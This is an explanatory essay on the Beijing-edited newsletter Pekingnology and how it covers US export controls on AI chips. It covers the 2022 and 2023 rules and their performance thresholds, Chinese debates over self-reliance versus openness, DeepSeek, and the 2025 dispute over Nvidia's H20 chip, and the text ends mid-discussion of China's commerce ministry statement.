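# Pekingnology on US export controls, chips and US–China technology rivalry

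## The newsletter and the US chip rules it writes about

Pekingnology is an English-language newsletter, edited in Beijing, that translates and comments on Chinese policy debates. Zichen Wang started it in May 2020, when he was a reporter for China's state news agency. Its readers are mostly foreigners who follow China for a living, in government, the press, universities and finance. Since 2022, some of its articles have covered export controls, which are government rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. The United States has used such rules to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. AI developers depend on those chips for compute, the processing power that trains and runs their models, so the controls directly affect how fast Chinese AI can advance and how Beijing responds.

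Chips are a small part of the newsletter's output. Pekingnology's *Sitemap* (2026), the running list of the year's posts, has about 160 titles. About a dozen mention AI, and none mentions chips, semiconductors or export controls, though the subject comes up in posts on other matters. Most of the year's posts are about the domestic economy, Taiwan, diplomacy and life in the countryside. Anyone who uses the newsletter to follow the chip dispute therefore relies on scattered posts, and it matters who picked them and why.

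### Wang, his think tank and the sister newsletters

Wang earned a bachelor's degree in Shandong in 2011 and joined Xinhua, the state news agency. He worked there for more than eleven years, including 29 months covering the European Union from Brussels, where he began Pekingnology as a personal project. The newsletter attracted foreign readers, and Wang describes it as having begun inside the state apparatus "without official approval". In October 2022, the month Washington issued its first sweeping chip rules, he left Xinhua for the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a think tank in Beijing. He spent a year at Princeton on a full fellowship, earned a master's degree in public policy there in 2025, and has been CCG's deputy secretary-general since December of that year. The biography in *A New Generation of Chinese Intellectuals*, an interview by the Washington think tank CSIS, agrees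 on his years at Xinhua and CCG and adds that Xinhua and the Chinese authorities gave him many internal awards.

Wang took the newsletter with him when he moved. Under his agreement with CCG, he remains the newsletter's editor, and the think tank "takes no position" on what appears there. Henry Huiyao Wang and Mable Lu Miao founded CCG and still lead it. According to Wang, CCG receives no budget from the Chinese government and is funded by donations and grants from companies and individuals, and by fees for services to the public and private sectors. Some of those fees could come from government clients, so "non-government" probably describes CCG's funding better than its distance from the state.

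The disclaimer about positions is fair, but Pekingnology has close ties to CCG. Thirteen of the newsletter's 2026 headlines begin with the name of CCG's president, Henry Huiyao Wang. Other posts are invitations to CCG's forums or transcripts of them.

CCG also hosts The East is Read, a second newsletter that draws mostly on mainland Chinese sources. Wang edits it too. Yuxuan Jia, who joined CCG straight from Beijing Foreign Studies University, has been its associate editor since July 2023. In their mottoes, Pekingnology is "China's opinion page A" and The East is Read is page B. A third newsletter, CCG Update, reports on the think tank itself. The three republish one another's posts, so an item in Pekingnology's list may have appeared first in one of the others.

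Jia does more work on Pekingnology than her title at the sister newsletter suggests, and many of the translations from the summer of 2026 carry her byline. In June 2026 Pekingnology's home page also credited Zhu Yutao, Xinyi Qu and Yiyang Xu, and the newsletter directory Reletter also lists Qingqu Yuan as a writer. Some contributors are students. Zhu's profile lists an undergraduate course in diplomacy, and two students, one of them a CCG intern, share a byline with Wang on a 2023 post about Liu Shijin, a former vice-president of the State Council's research centre.

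### What it publishes

Much of the newsletter is translation, and the delay between the original and the translation varies, as two examples from 2026 show. On 24 June Pekingnology (2026) ran an op-ed by Michael Jinghan Zeng, a professor in Hong Kong, that had come out in Chinese the day before. Jia wrote a short introduction and linked to the original. Xu Gao, chief economist of Bank of China International, posted a book chapter he had written on investment to his own WeChat account on 31 May. The newsletter carried it on 2 August, three days after a Politburo meeting had made investment topical, with an introduction connecting the two. Washington has changed its chip rules often, so a comment on them that is translated two months late may be about a rule that has since been replaced.

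Other posts relay official statements, such as readouts of calls between leaders or an ambassador's warning to Manila, with a few lines of context. Statements on trade usually come from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs China's trade talks and export controls. These posts are very good evidence of what Beijing wanted foreigners to hear, but much weaker evidence of what officials think.

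In his own commentary, Wang often starts from a foreign reading of China that he believes is wrong, as in "Beijing Did Not Simply 'Write the Script'" (May 2026) and "Stop Crying Over the China 'Trap'" (August 2025). Henry Huiyao Wang's columns regularly argue for interdependence and cooperation, and in a 2026 headline he calls cooperation between China and the US on AI "a Must". His columns present his own views and, in effect, those of the institution he leads, so they should not be treated as a sample of Chinese opinion.

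### Reading it as evidence of Chinese opinion

Everything in the newsletter was already public or was meant by its author to be. The authors are mainly professors, economists, executives and former officials, and those who work in mainland China publish under limits on speech. They have good reason to soften or omit criticism of self-reliance, the official aim of commanding key technologies at home, even if they think it is an expensive mistake.

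Xu Gao's chapter shows how such writing works. He wants China to invest more, though many economists think it already invests too much and consumes too little. He begins with the government's 2026 work report, which puts a robust domestic market first among the year's tasks. He then grants that consumption is the goal, quoting Xi Jinping on people's needs for a better life, and presents investment as the means to it, citing the five-year plan. He does have a real argument, which is that China generates less than 60 per cent as much electricity per head as the United States and AI will raise demand, but the reader has to find it among the citations. A view's absence from the newsletter therefore proves very little, since perhaps few people hold it or perhaps nobody wants to print it.

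The editors' preferences also affect what they select. CCG favours openness to trade, investment and foreign students. Editors with that outlook, writing for foreigners, are likely to notice an economist who warns against import substitution (a policy of replacing foreign products with domestic ones) sooner than an engineer who demands it. Measuring this tilt would take a systematic comparison with the Chinese press.

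In June 2026, Pekingnology published a rebuttal to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, which had reported that Chinese firms receive far larger industrial subsidies than firms elsewhere, with semiconductors among the favoured sectors. The newsletter summarised the OECD's claim accurately in a paragraph, then printed the rebuttal in full. Zhu He and Guo Kai of the China Finance 40 Forum, a Beijing think tank, examined more than 5,300 listed companies and found that emerging industries depend little on subsidies or bank credit. They also criticised the OECD for drawing a sweeping conclusion from 525 firms, 147 of them Chinese. The rebuttal is serious work, but it covers only listed companies. Huawei, the most important Chinese designer of AI chips, is not listed, so the study cannot establish how much the state supports the part of the chip industry that US controls target. Pekingnology's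 introduction does not mention this limitation.

The newsletter is, however, easy to check. Its translations link to the Chinese originals, and its editors flag doubtful material. In May 2026, for example, they described a purported reply from China's top court on discrimination as "seemingly credible but unverified". They also publish a good deal that is uncomfortable in China, including the 2026 posts "SHEIN Muzzles Chinese Media", "Hebei's Villages Are Freezing" and one on scholars who argue that the social security system fails to narrow inequality.

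The commentary is more guarded than those headlines suggest. When a historical article by Xinhua set off rumours that Beijing meant to take over private firms, Pekingnology called the rumours "much ado about very little". The same piece conceded that private enterprise has become more constrained, and listed delayed payments, arbitrary fees and difficulty getting finance. The criticism is genuine, but it is part of a defence of Beijing's intentions. Judging by the headlines, the bluntest posts are about domestic conditions, while those on foreign affairs more often correct foreigners. Chip controls involve both, so the newsletter's candour about a domestic issue like village heating is not much of a guide to how candid it will be about Huawei.

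Wang says that an AI model often produces the first draft of a translation, which people then review and correct. For commentary, he says he works out the points and the logic himself and has ChatGPT help write them up. This seems reasonable for a small newsletter, but it limits close reading, because the exact shade of an English word may come from the model or the editor rather than the Chinese author. For example, Pekingnology uses "stranglehold technologies" to translate a Chinese phrase for technologies that foreign suppliers can cut off. The phrase is literally about gripping someone by the neck. Other translators write "chokepoint", which sounds more like engineering and less like assault. When an argument depends on such a word, the linked original is the text to consult.

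In the summer of 2026 the newsletter ran a post titled "The Select Committee on China Finds Something to Like in Pekingnology". The House of Representatives created that committee in 2023 to examine competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and it is an unfriendly reader for a Beijing newsletter. Its interest suggests that people on the US side of the dispute find the material usable. That interest is weaker evidence of balance, since a congressional committee has its own reasons for preferring some Chinese texts to others.

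### The rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued the rules that started the present dispute. They required sellers to get a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and the Bureau said it would normally refuse one. The rules covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The Bureau included data speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links between the chips limit how much of their processing power can be used. It also claimed authority over such chips made anywhere in the world with American technology, including those made for Nvidia in Taiwan.

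A ban on chips alone would have left China free to make its own, so the Bureau restricted chipmaking tools as well. American equipment needed a licence if it was going to a Chinese factory that made any of the following:

- logic chips at the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or finer, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those generations
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres or finer
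- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

The Bureau then restricted know-how. "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, now needed a licence to help such factories develop or make chips. The effect was immediate because chipmaking machines need constant attention from people who understand them. Within days ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

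The Bureau justified the rules by saying that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had said more broadly that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

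A rule against military use leaves ordinary commerce alone, at least in principle, whereas a policy of keeping the largest possible lead makes Chinese progress itself the problem. The broader policy also adds to what AI researchers call race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers or states to move faster and take less care because the other might get ahead. Much of the Chinese argument about the controls depends on which policy one believes the US is pursuing.

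### The revision of October 2023 and the arithmetic of a legal chip

Nvidia found the gap in the 2022 rule almost at once. Its A100 chip scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions. The company kept the processor, cut the links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result to China as the A800. It did much the same with the newer H100, which became the H800.

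On 17 October 2023 the Bureau closed this route by dropping the condition about links. What remained was the measure of processing power, which now got the name total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to hold each number. A typical AI chip can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score for both, and a maker gains nothing by quoting the shorter format. The rule also ignores "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that doubles the speeds Nvidia advertises. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without it. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. The H20, which Nvidia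 designed for China after the revision, does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under half the threshold and about 15 per cent of the H100's score.

The Bureau foresaw that a chipmaker might split one forbidden chip into several permitted ones, so it added a second measure, performance density. This is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

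| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 |

A chip for data centres needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. For some chips below these limits, the seller must at least notify the government before the sale. This applies from a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and from a TPP of 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 is 32 points below the first TPP limit and about a tenth below the second density limit. It was almost certainly designed to stay just under the limits, but the US government demanded a licence for it anyway in 2025.

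The same revision widened the list of restricted tools. It also extended the chip controls to more than forty other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, to stop buyers from going through third parties.

TPP doesn't account for memory, which is a real weakness. A chip running a finished model often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips at high speed. The standard H100 has 80 gigabytes and reads its memory more slowly. The H20 is therefore better for running models, as opposed to training them, than its TPP implies. The H200, a central case in the US rules of 2026, combines the H100's processor with more and faster memory, but its TPP is the same as the H100's, at 15,832.

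In December 2024 the Bureau began requiring a licence to sell HBM to China as a separate part, including HBM that South Korean firms make with American technology. Memory already packaged inside a permitted chip such as the H20 stayed legal, so the rule mainly affected Chinese chip designers, above all Huawei. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's and also need HBM.

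## 2022 to 2024: make everything at home, or keep trading technology

None of Pekingnology's 2022 headlines names the October chip rules. The four most closely related posts on its list for that year cover Huawei's finances, a Chinese-backed purchase of a British chip plant, a book on innovation, and the case for an open economy. All four appeared before Washington issued the rules, so people were already arguing over how much China should make for itself. That question became more important once the rules reduced what China could buy.

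In August 2022 Wang translated a memo in which Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told staff to put survival first, possibly until 2025. Ren expected a painful decade and blamed the war, the pandemic and American "blockade and suppression". In the translation, Pekingnology's *Ren Zhengfei sends chill down Huawei & economy*, he tells staff to watch cash flow, close marginal businesses, and spend without limit only where survival depends on it. The translated passages never mention chips, but Wang added a note that US sanctions had made it very hard for Huawei to secure key supplies. Wang warned readers that nobody had confirmed the text. However, Kirton (2022), in *Huawei founder urges focus on cash flow, survival in downturn*, reported Huawei as saying that the memo was an e-mail for employees, which comes close to confirming it.

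A company that cannot buy a technology can try to buy the firm that owns it, and Wang wrote about two such cases. Pekingnology's *Chinese-backed Dutch takeover of UK wafer fab*, also from August 2022, examined the purchase of Newport Wafer Fab in Wales by Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, Wingtech. Wang thought the security objections were weak, since even the deal's leading critic in Parliament admitted that the plant was not cutting-edge. He also criticised Wingtech for staying silent and thought the deal was unlikely to succeed. In November the British government ordered Nexperia to sell 86 per cent of the plant, as Morrison Foerster's *Reflections on the UK Government's Decision to Unwind Nexperia's Acquisition* recounts.

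The second case, in Pekingnology's *How China acquires the crown jewels* (2024), concerns a bankrupt Californian maker of chip-design software. A Hong Kong steel magnate's company bought it in 2017, and Politico presented the sale as part of a Chinese raid on American technology. Siemens bought the business in 2020, yet four years later Wang found a research institution still citing the 2017 purchase as evidence of Chinese deviousness. The sale to Siemens makes the case a poor example of a Chinese state plan, though know-how could still have leaked before it.

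The remaining option was to make the technology at home, and a book excerpt in the newsletter explained why China had done badly at this in chips. Yin Li, in *Lessons from Success & Failure*, compared Huawei's rise in telecoms equipment, which planners had hardly foreseen, with the chip industry that the government had been trying to build since the 1990s. State firms met their targets by importing production lines and blueprints. When newer technology appeared, officials started new programmes and abandoned the old firms, so skills never accumulated. Li, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, expected that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would now have to work with domestic suppliers, probably beginning with an older generation of chips. He doubted that subsidies could make this work unless its managers had a coherent strategy and the freedom to carry it out.

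Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist in Shenzhen with a large Chinese audience, worried more about China closing itself off. In Pekingnology's *Zheng Yongnian highlights "no reason to change opening-up policy"*, from September 2022, Wang traced Zheng's alarm to a historical paper that defended the closed-door policies of the Ming and Qing dynasties. That alarm was unrelated to chips, but by 8 December, two months after the American rules, Zheng was listing high-end chips among the fields in which the West was trying to decouple from China. Pekingnology's translation, *Zheng Yongnian on Openness, Market of ideas, and Scientific Innovation*, probably ran in early 2023, since it is missing from the 2022 list.

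Zheng described two schools of thought in China. One holds that China can develop every technology by itself and that a blockade will only speed this up. Zheng said this view had a big audience and mocked its idea of a "win-win", in which China wins twice. The other school, his own, holds that China's progress has depended on world markets and Western technology and will continue to, though less than before. China should therefore open further, even unilaterally. His main evidence is the Soviet Union, which he says matched the West in weapons for a while and then stagnated in isolation. He also says, incorrectly, that it put a man on the moon. The Soviet example is a fair warning against choosing isolation, but it offers less guidance to a country that others are shutting out, because Beijing doesn't control American export licences.

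### Jiang Xiaojuan's three exchanges

Jiang Xiaojuan dealt with that difficulty more directly. She is an economist who once helped oversee science and technology policy as deputy secretary-general of the State Council, China's cabinet. Pekingnology translated her 12 March 2024 op-ed in Beijing Daily, the capital's Party newspaper, as *Jiang Xiaojuan warns against overemphasizing import substitution*. The Chinese headline is only about what China should do now that globalisation is speeding up again. The editors added import substitution to the English headline, which is fair to her text but makes it sound more combative.

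People in China, Jiang wrote, tend to think of technology cooperation as one bargain, in which foreigners bring technology and get access to the Chinese market. She described three:

- **Market for technology.** This bargain still has a lot of life in it, because multinationals can no longer compete in China unless they bring their best technology.
- **Technology for market.** Chinese companies with competitive technology use it to get into foreign markets.
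- **Technology for technology.** Chinese firms may not have the most advanced technology, but they hold essential positions in the supply chains of leading industries. That gives them something to trade and helps China keep pace with other countries.

Jiang's example of the second bargain is the battery maker CATL, which agreed in February 2023 to help Ford build a battery factory in Marshall, Michigan. Ford would pay for the plant, and CATL would supply patents, technology and services. By her account, an investigation in the House of Representatives halted construction in July, and in December Ford said it would restart, aiming for production by 2026. She takes this as proof that Chinese companies can trade technology for access to a rich market. It also shows how easily politicians can interrupt such a deal, even when the American partner wants it and China has the better product.

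Jiang then argued that even when China can develop a product entirely at home, "doing everything it can all by itself" is not the best path. Many Chinese commentators, by contrast, treat control of a complete industrial chain as the answer to outside pressure. Jiang's objection was that making everything at home gives up the benefits of specialisation: economies of scale, faster innovation, the use of other countries' resources and a share of the world market. A country that insists on making every component spreads its engineers and capital over thousands of products, including many that others already make better. Jiang did not quantify these losses, so her argument can't be used to judge how much extra cost security would justify.

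She conceded that some self-sufficiency is necessary. In the past China bought technology in competitive markets, where it could replace one supplier with another. The technologies it needs most now often belong to one company or a handful, and what she called "unfair suppression" has made some of them impossible to import. China must therefore concentrate on stranglehold technologies, which she acknowledged was a significant shift. But she thought foreign technology would still give Chinese developers a higher starting point, and that the more China invents, the more it will have to trade.

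The newsletter's introduction omits this concession, although the concession probably covers advanced chips, which the op-ed never mentions by name. Jiang was also restrained for the time. In the same month, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called the American controls absurd, according to the US policy journal American Affairs.

Her call for balance was close to official policy. In July 2024 a Party plenum adopted both self-reliance and opening up as goals, which the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2024) pointed out contradict each other. Because the Party endorses both, economists who disagree sharply can all claim its support.

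### The case for a guaranteed home market

Ju Jiandong of Tsinghua University and Lu Feng of Peking University wanted China to replace foreign technology with its own much more deliberately. Their work is available in English in CSIS's translation library, but neither name appears in Pekingnology's headlines for 2022 or 2024.

Ju spoke in May 2022, five months before the chip rules. In CSIS's *Industrial Structure Upgrading Requires Forming an "Innovation-Scale" Virtuous Cycle*, he described a loop in which research improves a product, the better product wins customers, and the profits pay for more research. He argued that Chinese chipmakers couldn't enter this loop because phone makers could buy better American chips. The US cut off firms such as Huawei that challenged its lead but kept selling to everyone else, so second-best Chinese chips had no buyers.

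His remedy was to reserve at least 30 per cent of the Chinese market for Chinese technology. He illustrated it with a tax on phone makers that use too few domestic chips:

| Share of a company's phones with Chinese chips | Punitive tax |
|---|---|
| 30% or more | none |
| 20% to 30% | 20% |
| 10% to 20% | 50% |
| 5% to 10% | 100% |
| Under 5% | 400% |

In Ju's example, Apple used no Chinese chips and would pay the top rate. Since phones with domestic chips would be worse and might have to sell below cost, the state would guarantee their makers a 10 per cent profit. Ju proposed spending 2 trillion yuan (then about 300 billion dollars) a year on the whole programme for ten years, and claimed it would add a percentage point to growth. He called the proposal an initial suggestion and invited criticism. An obvious criticism is that phone buyers and taxpayers would pay for the programme whether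 or not the chips improved.

Lu also saw that Chinese chip companies lacked customers at home, but he thought the American controls would help them find some. CSIS dates his article, *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, to 5 December 2022, though it opens by referring to 2023. In it, Lu observed that China has companies at nearly every stage of chipmaking, but that they traded mainly with foreigners. Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, ordered its chips from TSMC in Taiwan. A Shanghai company built China's first etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon, but mainland factories wouldn't buy them until Taiwanese factories had. Chinese firms began ordering from one another only under sanctions.

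Lu wanted the state to complete the process in two steps. Chinese factories would first replace American equipment with Chinese, Japanese, Korean and European machines, then replace the remaining foreign machines with Chinese ones. He proposed starting with 28-nanometre chips, which he considered achievable, and moving on to 14 nanometres and smaller. A committee answering directly to the Party leadership would coordinate the firms, as one had for the atomic bomb. But companies would do the work, and their products would have to compete on price and performance. Lu also accepted that the chain need not be entirely domestic, provided nobody could cut it off. He is therefore closer to Jiang than the slogan of making everything at home suggests. They differ mainly over how much of the chain China must be able to run alone.

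He also wanted Beijing to use its market as leverage. If ASML obeyed Washington and withheld its best lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, China could block it from selling its ordinary machines in China. If China dominated the production of older kinds of chips, it could withhold them in response to an embargo on advanced ones. He uses some figures badly. He says that Nvidia and Qualcomm each earn more than 70 per cent of their income in China, but for Nvidia the figure was then about a quarter. He dismisses advanced chips as a tiny share of the market because those below 10 nanometres made up 2 per cent of world capacity in 2021, yet by his own account advanced chips brought in half of TSMC's revenue.

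### Banned sales and lagging tools

All three of Jiang's exchanges require a seller who is free to sell. The Chinese market does attract companies as she describes, and Nvidia redesigned its chips for it, but Washington decides what Nvidia can sell there. For the best AI chips, "market for technology" stopped working in October 2022, and only her concession about stranglehold technologies still applied. Her argument is stronger for technology that remains on sale, which in early 2024 included some very important machines.

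American Affairs' *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* describes how Chinese factories used older Western lithography machines to make chips as fine as 7 nanometres. Factories could rely on these machines while domestic toolmakers caught up, which is what Jiang meant by a higher starting point. But access to them was shrinking, since the October 2023 rules had already restricted some older ASML models.

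Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, released in August 2023, offers evidence for both sides. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports that HiSilicon designed its main chip and SMIC made it. Only months earlier, Lu had written that SMIC did not dare take Huawei's orders for fear of sanctions, but this was no longer true when the phone came out. According to American Affairs, the controls had pushed the two companies to work closely together, which fits Lu's broader claim that sanctions make Chinese firms buy from one another. But the SMIC plant that makes Huawei's most advanced designs, including chips for data centres, almost certainly relies on many ASML machines, so a fully domestic factory could not have made the phone's chip in 2023.

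The weak point in Lu's plan is how long such a factory would take to build. American Affairs expected Chinese firms to build lines largely free of Western equipment at 40 nanometres first, then at 28, probably during 2024, and only later at 14, 10 and 7. Chips at 28 nanometres are good enough for most uses in a car, but Nvidia's A100, the AI chip restricted by the 2022 rules, is a 7-nanometre design from 2020. Even on schedule, Lu's plan would leave AI developers short of compute for years. He offers them little in the meantime except the argument that a country must learn the easier step first. He may well be right about that, and Yin Li's history of imported production lines supports him.

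The October rules' embargo on the best American chips protects Chinese ones much as Ju's proposed tax would, without Beijing having to collect anything. Senior people in the industry told American Affairs that companies would still prefer the best available tools but were under growing pressure to buy Chinese. This lends some support to Ju's claim that domestic suppliers need a push to find customers. But having customers doesn't by itself make a supplier good, and by 2023 one of the industry's leaders was complaining about the results.

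Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua professor, heads the chip-design branch of the China Semiconductor Industry Association and advises the government. In November 2023 he told the annual chip-design conference that much of the industry would lose money that year. He blamed overcrowding and a "blind pursuit" of success, according to South China Morning Post's *China chip design expert warns of losses due to industry overcrowding*. The trade journalist Amanda Liang headlined her report of the warning *China chip industry expert warns against blind pursuit of import substitution*. China then had 3,451 chip-design companies, 208 more than a year earlier, Greg Gao reported for JW Insights. That June, Wei had complained that 62 listed chip designers together spent only $2.9 billion a year on research. Digitimes quotes him as saying this would pay for about ten designs at 5 nanometres.

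Those figures are a serious problem for any scheme that allocates market share, because a quota can keep hundreds of weak firms in business when the industry needs a few strong ones. Sales are a poor test of whether this is happening. Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025) reports that revenue in Chinese chip design grew by 156 per cent between 2018 and 2024, a period that includes the year Wei warned about losses.

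Wei doesn't oppose self-reliance, though. China Policy's *re-globalisation in semiconductor industry should emphasise cooperation, not division of labour* notes that he has argued for giving foreign companies access to China's market for AI applications. That proposal is very close to Jiang's first exchange. By December 2024 he was urging the industry to build its own technological ecosystem and find designs that don't need the most advanced factories, according to The Star's *China must innovate in semiconductor design or fall behind the global market* (2024). The number of design companies had meanwhile passed 3,600, by the count in Geopolitechs' *Wei Shaojun*, despite his warning about overcrowding.

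Lu's idea that ordinary chips give China leverage was tested in 2025, again with Nexperia. The Dutch government took temporary control of the company, and China stopped exports from the company's plant in Dongguan. Bruegel's *Nexperia crisis wake-up call for Europe's approach to Chinese investment* describes how China lifted the ban on 9 November and the Dutch minister suspended his control ten days later, after heavy Chinese pressure. The chips were cheap, and withholding them worked much as Lu had predicted. But China's leverage came from its place in a foreign company's supply chain, the kind of position Jiang wanted Chinese firms to hold, and a closed domestic chain would not have provided it.

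### Jiang returns to the subject

Jiang spoke about openness again at a Peking University symposium on 22 November 2025, a month after the Party adopted its recommendations for the next five-year plan. The East is Read published a translation as *Jiang Xiaojuan*. She said that China had long encouraged exports over imports, and inward investment over outward, because its industry was weak. She argued that it should now give both directions equal weight, and that investing abroad with Chinese technology should matter as much as importing foreign technology. She also wanted domestic rules to move towards those of high-standard trade agreements, with fewer and more transparent industrial subsidies, which would be hard to reconcile with Ju's guaranteed profits.

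Her basic view had not changed. She had broadened the second of her three exchanges, technology for market, into a general recommendation, and she put more stress on reform at home as the condition for opening up. She did not repeat the concession about stranglehold technologies or mention chips, probably because her subject was the plan's chapter on opening up. The omission is therefore weak evidence that she had changed her mind about the need for domestic substitutes. Beijing has since been moving away from sharing technology. The Wire China's *China's New Technology Trap* (2026) describes it tightening the law to keep more of its best technology at home.

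## 2025: DeepSeek, the H20 chip and Beijing's answer

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a young company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through problems step by step and performed almost as well as OpenAI's best. A week later Nvidia lost nearly 600 billion dollars in market value in a day because investors began to doubt that good AI needed so many expensive chips. Washington had been trying for more than two years to keep China short of compute, and many people in China took R1 as proof that the effort had failed.

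### What the newsletter made of DeepSeek

Wang published *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020* on Pekingnology while Nvidia's shares were still falling. DeepSeek was not commenting publicly, so he translated an interview that Lu Zhengzhe, who ran the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had given two years before the October 2022 export controls. Lu said the fund used neural networks to pick shares. It had spent nearly 200 million yuan on computing in three years, more than half of it on hardware, and put about 70 per cent of its revenue back into research.

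Wang's own comments mostly concerned who deserved credit for DeepSeek. Beijing had spent the previous year cracking down on funds like High-Flyer, and some in China blamed an earlier crackdown on video games for the lack of a Chinese Nvidia. He predicted that China hawks abroad and the Chinese government would both claim that the state had nurtured DeepSeek, and added "LOL". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) later described Chinese leaders who seemed surprised by their developers' success and then invited the developers to high-level meetings. That account fits Wang's skepticism better than the hawks' claim.

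The first official reaction he found came from the Communist Party's publicity department in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province. *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek* (2025), Pekingnology's translation, puts the cost of training R1 at 5.576 million dollars, less than a tenth of what the officials said OpenAI had spent on GPT-4o. They argued that DeepSeek had made up for weaker chips with better model design, and that "unilateral containment measures cannot halt" China's progress. Baptista and Diviggiano of Reuters reported that the essay drew more than 100,000 readers. It was also more careful than much of the celebration, since the officials told readers to stop swinging between believing that China is light years ahead and believing that it is decades behind.

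The cost figure doesn't support as much as they claim. It comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of two dollars an hour, and said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers found clever ways around the slow connections between chips, but the H800's processor was as powerful as the H100's, so V3 is poor evidence of what a Chinese company can do without top American processors.

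The Zhejiang officials also didn't say how many chips DeepSeek could use, and neither did Wang. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025) reports that Liang Wenfeng, who founded both DeepSeek and the fund, began buying Nvidia chips by the thousand in 2021. *Deepseek*, an annotated interview with Liang in ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology, relays an estimate of about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. Liang says in the interview that money has never been his problem, but the ban on advanced chips is. Wang linked to the interview but didn't mention this remark, which is about the most relevant thing anyone at DeepSeek had said about export controls.

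The controls may well have pushed DeepSeek to economise, as the Zhejiang officials believed. But a company that gets more out of each chip still benefits from having more of them, and DeepSeek has acted accordingly. In September 2025 the Taipei Times (2025) cited a report that DeepSeek trained some models on Huawei's chips but kept Nvidia's for the largest. DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in 2024, but Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 it was seeking more funds for an expansion that included computing capacity.

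That winter Wang also recorded a Pekingnology podcast, *Peking Playbook Unscripted 20250128* (2025), with about six of its 35 minutes on whether the controls work. The newsletter also ran a 2019 speech by Liang, translated in full by Geopolitechs. Liang talked about the future of computer-driven investment, called the American funds "our teachers", and never mentioned chip controls.

### How the H20 got into a trade war

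Nvidia legally sold the H20, its chip for the Chinese market, until April 2025, when the White House announced that it would restrict sales of the H20 and the MI308, a similar chip from AMD (AP, 2025). Nvidia put the cost at $5.5 billion, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*.

The two governments were by then fighting over tariffs. They agreed a truce in Geneva in May and almost immediately accused each other of breaking it. After a second round of talks, in London in June, Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce secretary, said China had been "slow-rolling" exports of rare-earth magnets, which go into electric motors. CNN quotes him as saying that in response "we put on our countermeasures", which included curbs on chip-design software. Later in June he told Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu (2025) of Bloomberg that China would deliver rare earths and the United States would then remove the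 countermeasures.

On 14 July Nvidia announced that it had permission to sell the H20 again, just after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met President Trump. The next day Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack" and was selling them only Nvidia's fourth-best chip (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). He gave Reuters another explanation that day: "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets."

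These explanations can both be true, but they are hard to reconcile. If Washington wanted China to depend on the H20, selling the chip served its own interests, and Beijing had little reason to supply magnets in exchange.

### The ministry's reply

MOFCOM answered on 18 July, a day after its minister met Huang in Beijing. Wang translated the statement the same day in Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025). In it, a spokesperson replies to a question that raised two American claims: that the H20 approval was part of the trade negotiations, and that Washington was selling the chip because Huawei already made an equivalent and the US didn't want China to achieve full import substitution.

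The spokesperson answered the first claim with a sequence of events. The spokesperson said that after London, China approved export applications for controlled goods where they met its legal conditions, and that in early July Washington "reciprocally lifted" the curbs discussed there. On this account, the exchange was finished before Nvidia announced anything. The wording also presents China's half of the bargain as routine licensing. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's foreign service, uses "accordingly" where Pekingnology uses "reciprocally", which makes the exchange sound a little less like a swap.

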